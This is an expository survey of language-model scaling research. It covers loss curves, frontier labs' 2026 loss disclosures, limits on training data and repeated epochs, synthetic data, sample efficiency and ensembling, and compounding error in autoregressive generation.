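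In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed another theory, in which the smooth curve is the sum of many sudden steps. Suppose that predicting text takes a very long list of separate skills, such as closing a bracket or recalling the capital of Chad, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. Suppose also that the k-th most common skill is needed in proportion to 1/k², so the second is needed a quarter as often as the first and the third a ninth as often. All the skills after the n-th are then needed, in total, in proportion to about 1/n. A network that learns the most common skills first will therefore halve its remaining loss each time it doubles the number of skills it has, and its average loss will fall smoothly even though it learns each skill suddenly.

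Measurements on individual tokens partly support this. In Meta's OPT family, whose largest model has 1,400 times as many parameters as its smallest, a limited set of tokens accounts for most of the improvement at any given perplexity, and that set is much the same across model sizes. On the other tokens, the loss stagnates, or rises for a while before falling again. So models of different sizes seem to learn similar things in a similar order, and the larger ones get further.

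Both theories have competitors. Cagnetta and colleagues mention one study that found power laws in networks trained on random walks, which have no obvious power law in the data, and another that traced power laws to the way networks pack many features into the same few dimensions. If the second study is right, a better architecture might make the loss fall faster with scale, but if the curve comes from the text, developers would have to change the text instead.

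### From loss to abilities

If many small steps make up the curve, you can estimate from the average loss roughly how many steps a model has taken, but not which ones. Even on a single question, the loss doesn't determine whether the model answers correctly, because it depends only on the probability of the right option and not on how the rest is divided among the wrong ones. Suppose a question has four options, and one model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the others 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. It chooses correctly, with a loss of 1.20. Another model gives the right option 0.40 but a wrong one 0.50, so it chooses the wrong answer even though its loss is lower, at 0.92.

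Such differences tend to average out over many questions. Du et al. (2024) tested models on 12 datasets and found that pre-training loss predicted performance regardless of model size or the amount of training text. On some tasks, however, the models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even while their results on other tasks kept improving. The threshold was the same for all the tasks that showed this pattern.

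That is good evidence that loss measures something general, but it also makes particular abilities hard to forecast, because scores on a task stay flat until loss falls to the threshold. Researchers can find the threshold only after a model has crossed it, and only for tasks they thought to test. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI associates the start of groundbreaking results in mathematics with a model whose loss was about 0.76, and expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

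The average also hides differences between kinds of text. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), William Held and colleagues studied these differences by tracking the ratio between a model's losses in two domains instead of each loss separately. If one loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05 and the other to the power −0.03, the ratio changes by about 9% with every hundredfold increase in compute, and the domain with the smaller exponent falls further behind. If the weaker domain has the larger exponent, the gap closes.

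Held's team trained 255 transformers and found both patterns. Academic subjects converged as compute increased, while gaps between regional varieties of English narrowed or widened depending on the size of the population that spoke them. The largest training budgets were about 10²⁰ operations, several thousand times less than Chinchilla's, so these gaps may behave differently in frontier models. But there is no reason to expect all domains to improve at the same rate, and a general scaling law gives the most weight to whatever is most common in the test text. Scale could make a model excellent at ordinary prose and common programming languages, and its average loss could look healthy throughout, while some rarer kind of reasoning improved too slowly to be worth the money.

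### Whether frontier pre-training stalled

All these results come from controlled experiments. Labs mostly kept the loss curves of their largest commercial models secret until late 2026, and many people suspected that the loss had stopped improving. Raschka argued in 2025 that pre-training was merely boring, not plateauing, since most of the attention had moved to reinforcement learning. In November 2026 Pachocki published figures for OpenAI, and in December Kaplan did the same for Anthropic.

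OpenAI's figures cover 13 base models, all tested on the same held-out code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, then barely changed for nearly three years. GPT-4o was at 0.904, and GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was still close to GPT-4 by Mowshowitz's reading of the chart. The loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732.

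Cotra and Denain, writing for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to these points. The loss falls by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken six and a half years. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that the factor of seven depends on the method, and that other reasonable fits give anything from four to ten (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). A straight line also doesn't fit the years before 2026 especially well, since most of that fall had happened by GPT-4.

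Pre-training could still lower the loss during the flat stretch. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, had a loss of 0.876, clearly lower than GPT-4o's and apparently lower than that of the later GPT-5.2. OpenAI could already train a better predictor but kept releasing models built on weaker ones, presumably because large models are expensive to run and reinforcement learning was working so well. The flat line therefore reflects OpenAI's choices about what to build at least as much as the limits of pre-training.

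Anthropic's curve has no such long pause. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the values, including these:

| Date | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 |
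| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| November 2026 | unreleased model | 0.225 |

Anthropic used a different test text from OpenAI, so only the trends can be compared, not the losses themselves. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.027 a year in the first 15 months after Claude 1, and by about 0.016 a year between June 2024 and April 2026. From April 2026 it fell by about 0.02 to 0.03 a year counting only released models, depending on the month assigned to Fable 5.2, and by 0.043 a year including the unreleased model. This is a milder change than the sharp downward turn in 2026 that 机器之心 describes, and its size depends heavily on a single model that nobody outside Anthropic can use. According to Techkoll, METR similarly concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

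### Whether OpenAI's sudden fall is real

Mowshowitz raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o's had about 200,000. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same file needs fewer of them, and each carries more information. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the test code, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then represent real progress, and part of the plateau would be due to the tokenizer change. But this error would make newer models look worse, so it can't explain why the loss later fell so steeply, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in the other direction.

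The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits. This matters less for comparing the models than for measuring any one of them, because all 13 predicted the same code, and an unusually easy file is easy for all of them. A small sample could still favour models that are good at one style of programming.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has raised the more specific doubt that the steep fall in loss could be an artefact of the choice of test. OpenAI measured the loss on code, and its recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so they could have improved a great deal at predicting programs and only a little at predicting anything else. Raschka welcomed the chart as proof that pre-training was still improving, but he gives the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work behind such gains, so he and Ord largely agree on the facts.

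In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov computed losses for the base models behind 19 open reasoning models, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. All of the text was newer than the models' training data, and he corrected for their different tokenizers. The three losses correlated strongly, so a model's loss on code is a reasonable guide to its loss on other text. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI's models were not among the 19 and could have specialised more than the open ones did.

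If base models suddenly began improving seven times as fast, the finished models would probably show some sign of it, but Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index has a break in its trend at that point. The fall in loss may overstate the improvement. Three METR researchers suggested another explanation in a note of 5 December 2026. Models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, and the tests behind both indices let them write at length. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from better use of long outputs before 2026 and more from better base models afterwards, the overall trend could have stayed steady even as loss began falling faster. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and it fits the earlier history well, because o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss.

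The fall is probably real, though its size on text other than code is uncertain. Mowshowitz also doubts that it is an artefact. Anthropic's loss declined over the same period on a different test, and any tokenizer error has the wrong sign to explain the fall.

### What caused it

The charts show loss against time, and several things changed over time. OpenAI may have used more compute, better methods or better data, and AI systems may have helped to develop the methods.

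gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information already accounts for most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. In March 2026, right at the bend in METR's chart, it had a new model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the old problems were solved, the company could apply everything it had learned in the meantime and also use the computing power that it had accumulated but not yet put into a single run. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, which leaves time for a bigger run between Spud and GPT-6.2 some five or six months later. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, only that it is the explanation others have to beat.

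The main alternative explanation is that AI had begun to speed up the research itself. If OpenAI was catching up, the steep fall should end when the backlog runs out, and a company that never fell behind should speed up little or not at all. If AI was speeding up the research, the fall should continue, and other companies with equally good models should speed up at about the same time.

Anthropic's figures fit the first prediction better, because its loss kept declining through 2024 and 2025 and its acceleration in 2026 was slight or moderate. METR similarly attributes part of the difference between the two companies to OpenAI's flat period. AI may still have contributed, since both companies show some acceleration, but OpenAI's outlook is mild evidence against a large contribution. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pre-training could conceivably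 come as soon as 2027, which suggests that it doesn't think it has already had one. A few more quarters of data should help, because any acceleration from catching up should be temporary.

None of these explanations is scaling alone in the narrow sense, since two years of accumulated research would change the training recipe, and so would better methods that AI discovered. If a changed recipe lowered the loss, that shows pre-training had room to improve, but it isn't evidence that the old recipe would have reached the same loss with more compute.

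The corrected Chinchilla constants allow a rough estimate of how much compute the old recipe would have needed. They imply that, with a well-divided budget, the reducible loss shrinks in proportion to compute to the power −0.178. Applying this to OpenAI's code is a large assumption, and the answer also depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. If it were 0.5, going from 0.902 (o3's loss, and roughly GPT-5.2's) to 0.761 would take about 11 times as much compute. If it were 0.65, it would take about 100 times as much. After a two-year pause, an elevenfold increase is easy to imagine, but a hundredfold one is not. Scale could therefore account for nearly all of the improvement in the published losses or only a modest part of it. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would at least narrow the range.

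There is more evidence for Anthropic, because its models improved in 2026 while most of them stayed below 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan now considers a model's total training compute a much poorer guide to its ability than its loss. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations. For comparison, the 700-billion-parameter model in the table above would take 5.9 × 10²⁵. Kaplan still thinks compute matters a great deal, but says much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

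Scale and recipe are not fully separate, because some improvements to the recipe work only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. In the paper's made-up numbers, the design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A laboratory that never trained large models would have little reason to adopt it. Where such gains are common, progress can't be divided into a share from compute and a share from ideas, because the size of each gain depends on both.

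GPT-4.5, which comes closest among these models to a test of scaling alone, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement over GPT-4o was five times as large.

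## Finite text, and the gap in data efficiency between models and people

By the Chinchilla formula, a developer with a hundred times as much compute should train a model with about ten times as many parameters on about ten times as much text. Developers can buy more chips, but they depend on people having written enough text. In December 2024, Sutskever told the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that computing power keeps growing while data doesn't, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to fossil fuel and spoke of "peak data", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*.

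The worry about finite text combines two separate claims, that the supply of usable text is running out and that models need far more text than people do. The claims are related because text is scarce only relative to what a learner needs. If a network learned as much from a book as a student does, existing libraries would be more than enough to train it.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which starts with an estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. At an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, that gives some 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the median to 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

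The team then adjusts the stock for quality and repetition. Much of the web is junk, and the team thinks developers can use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. Models can also train on the same text more than once, which the team counts as multiplying the stock by three to five. The adjusted stock is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues projected that models would be using the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. That period has begun, but there is little sign that anyone has used up the stock. At the old growth rate, the largest datasets would have about 90 trillion tokens by the end of 2026. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of theirs, but Anthropic trained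 most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs only about 18 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock to run out at about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 500 times as many. This comparison can't rule out a shortage, because a company that trains a smaller network for longer, to make it cheaper to run, will need more text for the same compute.

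The stock also excludes images, video and pages that search engines don't index. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that including the unindexed pages would bring the total to 3,100 trillion tokens, though much of that is private. They estimate that the world's images and video are equivalent to another 1,650 trillion.

The number of tokens is a poor measure of their value, however. In small experiments covering 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, attributed a larger gain in efficiency to better datasets than to better models. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which several passes over filtered text beat training on an unfiltered collection ten times as large. One kind of text can also run short long before text in general does. Sedova, Seto and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under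 Data Constraints*, study how to use a small supply of text, such as text in a rarely written language. If the training mix contains too little of it, the model hardly learns the language, but if it contains too much, the model trains on the same examples repeatedly.

### Reading the same text again

A full pass over the training text is called an epoch. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for what extra epochs are worth. If a corpus has U different tokens and the model makes r passes after the first, the training is worth as much as one pass over

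U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−r/R\*)))

fresh tokens, where R\* is a fitted constant that controls how fast repetition loses its value. Suppose R\* is 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original text, sixteen are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens directly. Suppose a model trains twice on a billion tokens and ends up as good as one that trained once on 1.9 billion. The billion repeated tokens helped as much as 0.9 billion fresh ones, so each was worth 0.9 of a fresh token. In their experiments, tokens in the second pass were worth between 0.87 and 1.02. The average value of repeated tokens fell to a half after four or five passes for models that trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. If the four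 repeats in five passes have an average value of a half, the corpus is worth three times its size, which is at the low end of what Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

Repeated passes over the same text bring diminishing returns because the network has already learned most of what it can use elsewhere. Memorising the exact wording of a passage still lowers the loss on that passage, so training continues to reinforce it, but it doesn't improve predictions on new text. Eventually it makes those predictions worse, as the network starts to treat accidents of its training text as general patterns. Muennighoff's formula doesn't account for this overfitting, because it allows the benefit of an extra pass to fall to zero but not below.

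Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens as fresh and add a separate penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P × r × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. A larger network has more room to memorise, so doubling its size doubles the penalty, and doubling the amount of different text halves it. Chai and Xiong found much the same pattern. On a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number hardly changed.

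When a developer has plenty of compute but a fixed corpus, extra compute can still help if it goes into a larger network. Lovelace's team tested the model sizes and numbers of passes given by several formulas, using 500 million tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The ordinary Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, and the resulting model had a perplexity of 20.4. The team's own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model had a better perplexity of 17.7. With ordinary training settings, though, neither more passes nor more parameters help indefinitely.

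The order of the repetitions matters too. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the corpus several times in a row instead of going through the whole corpus each time, the loss rose by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, which is a large increase. Computer code also tolerated less repetition than books. The largest models had 2 billion parameters in Chai and Xiong's test and 2.2 billion in Lovelace's, so the exact numbers may not hold for frontier models.

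### Text written by models

If people can't write enough training text, models can generate more. The best-known objection is "model collapse". In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text generated by the previous one. Each model was worse than the one before, and rare content disappeared first.

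Suppose, for example, that a word makes up one in a thousand words of real text, and a model that matches this frequency writes a corpus of 1,000 words. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 37%. If it doesn't appear, the next model, trained on that corpus, will never write it. Rare words disappear much sooner than common ones, so each generation's text has less variety than the last.

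When models train on text generated by earlier models, a word can vanish from the training data only if the developer discards the real text. In *Is model collapse inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the real data and added each generation's output to it. They analysed linear regression, a simple statistical model, in which replacing the data every time made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulated, the k-th batch made up 1/k of the total, and the error it contributed shrank as 1/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stayed below 1.65 times its original level for any number of generations. Their experiments with small language models also showed no collapse when they kept the real data.

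Synthetic text is therefore safe in these conditions. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that it can also help. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text and had it generate more text without a prompt. A new model of the same size, trained from scratch on both the real and generated text, was clearly better than the first.

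The teacher learned only from the original 200 million tokens, but its generated text still helps because a network doesn't extract everything from its text in one run. The generated text gives the new network a second, slightly different account of the same material. Rephrasing works in a similar way, and Kim's team notes that developers of some of the strongest open models use it. Chai and Xiong tried an even milder change, splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass. This raised the loss by 0.01 bits per byte at four passes but lowered it by 0.15 at sixteen, because variety mattered much more after so many repetitions.

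Paraphrasing existing text cannot supply a fact that nobody recorded. A thousand paraphrases of an obituary all contain the same birthday, and they don't reveal the birthdays of people who have no obituary. Synthetic text can add more when something outside the model checks it. For example, a program can run generated code and discard whatever fails, and the test results are new information, at least to the model. The supply of text is therefore much easier to expand for programming and mathematics than for history or medicine.

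### How much text a person needs

Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 200 million words in 18 years. A large model's training set could plausibly contain 30 trillion tokens, which would take more than two million years to get through at that pace.

*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) describes a million-fold gap in sample efficiency between models and people, and calls it one of the central mysteries of the field. But the paper's figures, 30 trillion tokens for a model and 200 million for a person, give a 150,000-fold gap. If the 200 million are words, at about 0.8 words per token, the gap is 120,000-fold.

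Even the smaller number comes from comparing learners that end up knowing different things. A large model learns dozens of languages, tax law, organic chemistry and the plots of obscure television series, which is far more than any 18-year-old knows. A model that only had to match the 18-year-old might need far less text, though nobody knows how much less.

People also have advantages that a word count leaves out, and evolution is the one most often mentioned. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. It can't specify each synapse individually, the way a file of trained weights specifies each connection in a model. But it could contain a very good way of learning and a good starting arrangement.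 If so, evolution is more a reason to think that better learning methods exist than an excuse for the gap.

The contribution of the senses is harder to assess. A child who hears "cup" usually sees or holds one, and a few years of vision contain far more raw data than any library. But blind children also learn to speak fluently, so language can't depend on most of that data. Action may matter more, because a child who doesn't understand something can ask, drop the cup, or try again, and so learn about exactly what was unclear, whereas a pre-training corpus stays the same whatever the model has failed to learn. If this difference explains most of the gap, a better way of learning from fixed text would close only a little of it.

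### Fixed text and unlimited compute

To test how much better models could learn from limited text, Kim's team at Stanford fixed the corpus at 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with no limit on compute. That corpus happens to be about as much language as a person encounters in childhood.

With the usual settings, more compute soon stopped helping. Too many passes made the loss rise, and so did too many parameters, as a model with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million. The team then increased weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. A weight stays large only if the text keeps pushing it back up, which a pattern found throughout the corpus does far more than the wording of one passage. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, larger models were always better,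 and their losses fitted the formula

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. By this formula, even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 3.43.

Ensembling did better. The team trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and order of examples, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the 3.43 that the formula gives for a single network of unlimited size. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, is that there are often several clues to the right answer, and a single network tends to learn to use one of them. Networks with different starting points learn to use different clues, so the average draws on more of them.

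| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Best loss | Text the standard recipe would need for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, one unlimited network | 3.43 | 458 million |
| Unlimited number of unlimited networks | 3.17 | 1.03 billion |

The paper's headline result, a 5.17-fold saving in data, comes from the last row. It is an extrapolation from other extrapolations, since nobody can train infinitely many infinitely large networks. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, gave a 3.75-fold saving. They found similar savings when they repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the factor would stay about the same with more text.

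A single small model, which takes less compute to run than the ensemble, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage when the team trained it on text written jointly by eight models. The team also applied the approach to Meta's existing 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, training it further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion. That comparison overstates the benefit of the new recipe, because the 73-billion-token model used the original training settings, and changing the batch size alone had already given the 4-billion-token model much of its improvement.

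Later work has reported larger savings. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report a roughly 12.9-fold saving with a 1.8-billion-parameter model and only 100 million tokens. They use an ensemble that needs less compute, combining several versions of a network from a single training run. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) also found that ensembles delay overfitting and can beat one larger model for the same budget.

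The approach also works on data other than language. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, applied similar methods to molecules, DNA and crystals. To match their results, standard methods needed up to 56 times as much data on molecules and 24 times as much on DNA and crystals. These large multiples correspond to small changes in loss. In one of the runs on molecules, the loss fell from 0.610 to 0.594. Where extra data lowers the loss very slowly, matching even a small improvement takes much more data. The same is true of text. By Kim's curves, a fivefold saving in data corresponds to cutting the reducible loss by only about a third.

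### Quadrillions of parameters

Vegesna and colleagues, at the AI laboratory Q Labs, compare networks with the human brain and suggest that the remaining gap may exist because today's networks are far too small for the amount of text they are trained on. Chinchilla's rule gives a network one parameter for every 20 tokens. If each synapse counts as a parameter, a person has 500,000 for every token, ten million times as many.

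To work out how large a network should be, they fitted a formula that combines most of the ideas above:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ − F/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ

Here U is the number of different tokens, R the number of passes, N the size of each network and M the number of networks in the ensemble. The other letters are fitted constants.

- E and A/N^α are the irreducible loss and the cost of a finite network, as in the Chinchilla formula.
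- B/(UR)^β is the cost of finite training. It counts every token the network sees, so a repeated token lowers it as much as a new one.
- The term beginning with P is the overfitting penalty, in a more flexible form than Lovelace's simple one. With a single pass, R − 1 is zero and the penalty vanishes.
- The last term is the gain from ensembling. It is zero for a single network, and each additional one brings it closer to a ceiling. If μ were 1, two networks would give half the possible gain and ten would give 90%.

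Separate formulas set the weight decay, which has to rise steeply with both network size and the number of passes. This increase allows larger networks to keep improving on the same text. In tests with 16 times the compute used for fitting, the recommended settings came within 0.01 of the best loss.

The extrapolation behind the title is much larger. For a corpus of 5 trillion tokens and a budget of 10²⁹ operations, the formula gives about 1.7 quadrillion parameters, nearly 7,000 times as many as Chinchilla's rule. That total covers all the networks in the ensemble, so no single one would be that large. Some of the team's experiments used only 50 million tokens, 100,000 times fewer, and the budget is at least 1,000 times the compute Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. A formula that is accurate at 16 times its fitted compute can still be badly wrong this far out, particularly if it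 has this many constants.

There is also evidence that size doesn't explain the human advantage. Kim's experiments suggest that one infinitely large network with strong weight decay would need 2.29 times less data, and that infinitely many such networks together would need 5.17 times less. If people really are 150,000 times as efficient, that leaves a factor of about 29,000 unexplained. Either closing the gap requires a very different way of using all those parameters, or most of the gap has another cause.

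Still, a fivefold saving is valuable to a company that is short of text. At the historical growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, it would cover nearly two years' growth in dataset sizes, and a 12.9-fold saving would cover about three. Part of the apparent limit on supply also comes from the training recipe, since the same 200 million tokens gave very different results depending on how the team used them. Under the narrow reading of "scaling alone", more compute would have led to overfitting. Stronger weight decay is a small enough change to count as part of scaling, but ensembling changes what the developer trains. Some researchers go further and change the objective, for example with diffusion language models, which can fill in text in any order. Such changes let compute substitute for some of the missing text, though so far only in models far smaller than those said to be running out of it.

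## Whether predicting one token at a time breaks planning and lets errors compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued on a 2023 slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" that an early mistake can spoil the rest of a long answer, because a trained model writes one token at a time. If so, more training text and better predictions would be of limited use. People often confuse this with a later argument about training, which is that a network that always sees the true preceding text may never learn to plan. Better ways of generating text could fix the problem LeCun describes, but they can't make a network plan if it never learned how.

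### LeCun's formula

Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers, and that nothing ever brings it back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.01, the chance of a correct answer is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. Lowering e to 0.001 raises the chance at 1,000 tokens to 37%, but at 10,000 tokens it is below 0.01%. According to posts collected on the wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller but thinks only giving up autoregressive generation would solve the problem. He has proposed a different kind of system.

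Writing one token at a time is not a handicap in itself. The probability of any text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so a perfect next-token predictor would write whole proofs exactly as often as its source does. LeCun's formula applies to imperfect predictors, and Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three further assumptions behind it. Errors are independent of one another, they are equally likely at every position, and the model never recovers from them. LeCun's slide states the first of these openly, as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* shows, and he called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

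All three make a large difference. If errors are not independent, they may cluster in a few answers. Suppose a model never errs on 90% of questions and gets one token in ten wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is 1% per token, and 90% of its 1,000-token answers are correct. If errors were independent at the same average rate, only 0.004% of those answers would be correct.

Errors may also be concentrated at a few points in an answer. A long answer might contain 20 decisions, each with a 1% risk of error, while the other tokens only spell out those decisions. The chance of success is then 82%, whether the answer is 200 tokens long or 2,000.

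Recovery matters most for very long answers. Miranda suggests a model in which an answer is either on track or off track, and can return after going off. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the answer off track and a 10% chance of bringing it back, a very long answer has about a 91% chance of being on track at the end. Miranda proposes to test whether this model or LeCun's formula fits real systems, using systems whose output a proof checker can reject.

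### Following a plan for many steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to make an optimistic point. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps that it can complete with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p.

A model with a step accuracy of 99% has even odds (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% the task can be 693 steps long, and at 99.99% it can be 6,931. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Small gains in step accuracy can therefore overcome compounding error on a task of fixed length. METR has found that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time doubles about every seven months. Starting from 99%, doubling the feasible length takes a rise of half a percentage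 point in step accuracy, and doubling it again takes a quarter of a point.

The team then tested whether step accuracy stays constant. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave a number for each of many five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to −18. The task required no planning or recall of facts from training. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models got through many more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, even when both started out nearly perfect.

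Accuracy fell from turn to turn, even though the team counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the conversation did not cause their decline. But these models also did worse after seeing errors, so scale did not remove the effect.

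Pre-training may explain why a model imitates its own mistakes. It trains models to produce likely text, and on a page of sums with several wrong answers, another wrong answer is more likely than usual. LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent, so it can predict too many failures when errors cluster in a few answers and leave the rest correct, and too few when a model imitates its own mistakes.

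The effect disappeared in the versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to use a chain of thought. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The team suggests that reinforcement learning trains a model to complete the task instead of producing a likely continuation, or that the model works out each turn from scratch. Removing old turns from the prompt helped models without a chain of thought, which supports the second explanation. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully remove the effect.

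Chains of thought also let models do many more additions in a single turn. Without one, even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. With one, GPT-5 managed 2,176 in September 2025 with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute about long tasks concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added. The researchers treat such collapses as evidence that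 the models' reasoning is partly an illusion.

Sinha and colleagues reply that the models evidently had the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before making a mistake. A small, constant error rate could also explain the sudden collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model with a 1% chance of error on each move would solve the puzzle 53% of the time with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost never with ten. This doesn't prove that such errors caused the collapse.

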